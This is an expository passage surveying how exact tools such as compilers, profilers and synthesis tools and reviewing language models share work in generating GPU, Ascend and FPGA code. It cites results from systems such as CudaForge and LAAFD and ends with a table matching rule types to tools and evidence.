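Checking a numerical limit takes little judgement once someone has stated it. The compiler for *Vx* (2026), a programming language, adds up the bytes that a program places in each kind of memory and refuses any program that doesn't fit. In one example, a model's weights needed about 141 GB and the graphics processor had about 86 GB. The sum is exact, but the compiler compares it with the device's full capacity. The software that runs the model may leave less than that available, so a program can pass this check and still run out of memory.

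Models often exceed such limits when they write kernels. In *AgenticCANN* (2026), which generates code for Huawei's Ascend chips, attention kernels overran a 200 KB on-chip buffer because of a table whose size grows with the square of the text's length. At two bytes per entry, a 320-by-320 table fills the buffer. The paper suggests simulating memory use before compilation. A model would still have to redesign the kernel to process the table in pieces, but it wouldn't have to judge whether the result fits.

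A token limit works the same way, since the software that calls a model can count tokens and stop at the limit. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets. It includes a remedy that uses affine types in Rust to prevent a program from using the same allowance twice.

A reviewing model is more useful for deciding what to do about the measurements. *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Coder that writes GPU kernels and a Judge that reviews them. Exact tools compile each kernel, compare its output with a reference and measure its use of the hardware. If the kernel fails, the Judge explains the error. If it works, the Judge compares 24 measurements with the chip's specifications, including its register and shared-memory limits, and identifies what most limits the kernel's speed.

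In one case, the profiler showed that 23.7% of active thread groups were waiting for others to catch up. It could measure this delay but couldn't provide another algorithm. The Judge proposed a different way of combining results, which cut the number of waiting points from 16 to 2. The kernel went from 1.66 to 2.42 times the speed of the PyTorch version.

The experiment also tests whether a separate reviewer helps when both roles use the same model, OpenAI's o3. All versions except the single attempt had ten rounds on 250 tasks.

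| Version | Correct | Average speed-up | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 57.6% | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| No separate Judge | 90.8% | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Judge only corrects errors | 97.6% | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Judge only advises on speed | 88.4% | 1.51 | 1.06 |
| Judge does both | 97.6% | 1.68 | 1.11 |

The version without a Judge received the same kind of hardware measurements, so those measurements don't explain the difference. But the Judge adds a model call to each round, and the comparison doesn't control for the extra computation. The median rose much less than the average, which suggests that large gains on some tasks account for much of the improvement.

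*KernelClaw* (2026) separates models from exact checks more strictly. Its "Reviewer" consists of a compiler, an output check and a profiler that reports register and memory use, with no model. Models then read these reports to diagnose faults and plan changes.

*LAAFD* (Moraru, Kamalakkannan et al., 2026) translates C++ programs into designs for FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. A synthesis tool calculates how many clock cycles a design needs and how much of the chip it uses. A judging model reads the tool's report and either suggests improvements or ends the process. In one example, a design needed 65,543 cycles to process 65,536 numbers one at a time. The model suggested processing four at once, which gives a minimum of 65,536/4 = 16,384 cycles. The final design took 16,396 cycles, and the model correctly ended the process.

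On seven larger programs, the reports didn't fit in the model's input, so the researchers removed the figures on chip use. Five of the seven resulting designs used more on-chip memory than those from a conventional generator, in one case 2,756 blocks compared with 544. The missing figures may not be the cause, because the researchers had asked only for speed, and some smaller designs also used far more memory than hand-written ones. But an ordinary program could have compared the synthesis tool's figures with a limit without taking up any space in the model's input.

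### The division of work for each type of rule

The table groups formal rules by what the available tool still lacks. In every row, the exact check should run before a model rewrites anything.

| Type of rule | Work for exact tools | Work for models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, and a tool can decide it from the program (stream uses, borrowing, memory capacity) | Judge every draft and every repair | Write the program and repair the reported faults | Strong: compiler feedback raised average correctness on two hard Rust tasks by 33 percentage points |
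| Formal, but the tool needs a specification (memory safety across functions) | Search for violations within a bound, or check a proof | Propose contracts and settings, and judge whether a counterexample is realistic | Good: Linux accepted 14 fixes, though review confirmed only half of the reports on VibeOS |
| Formal, with no tool yet (a project's own rule about the order of calls) | Run a model-written checker that has accepted correct programs and rejected planted violations | Write the checker | Limited: many generated verifiers reject everything, and nobody has measured how far testing them first would help |
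| Stated only in words (the program does the intended work, or two files use the same unit) | Run tests and compare outputs | Answer narrow questions about programs that pass, with evidence that a person or a further test can confirm | Weak: a model found 117 apparent failures that tests had missed, but people confirmed few of them |
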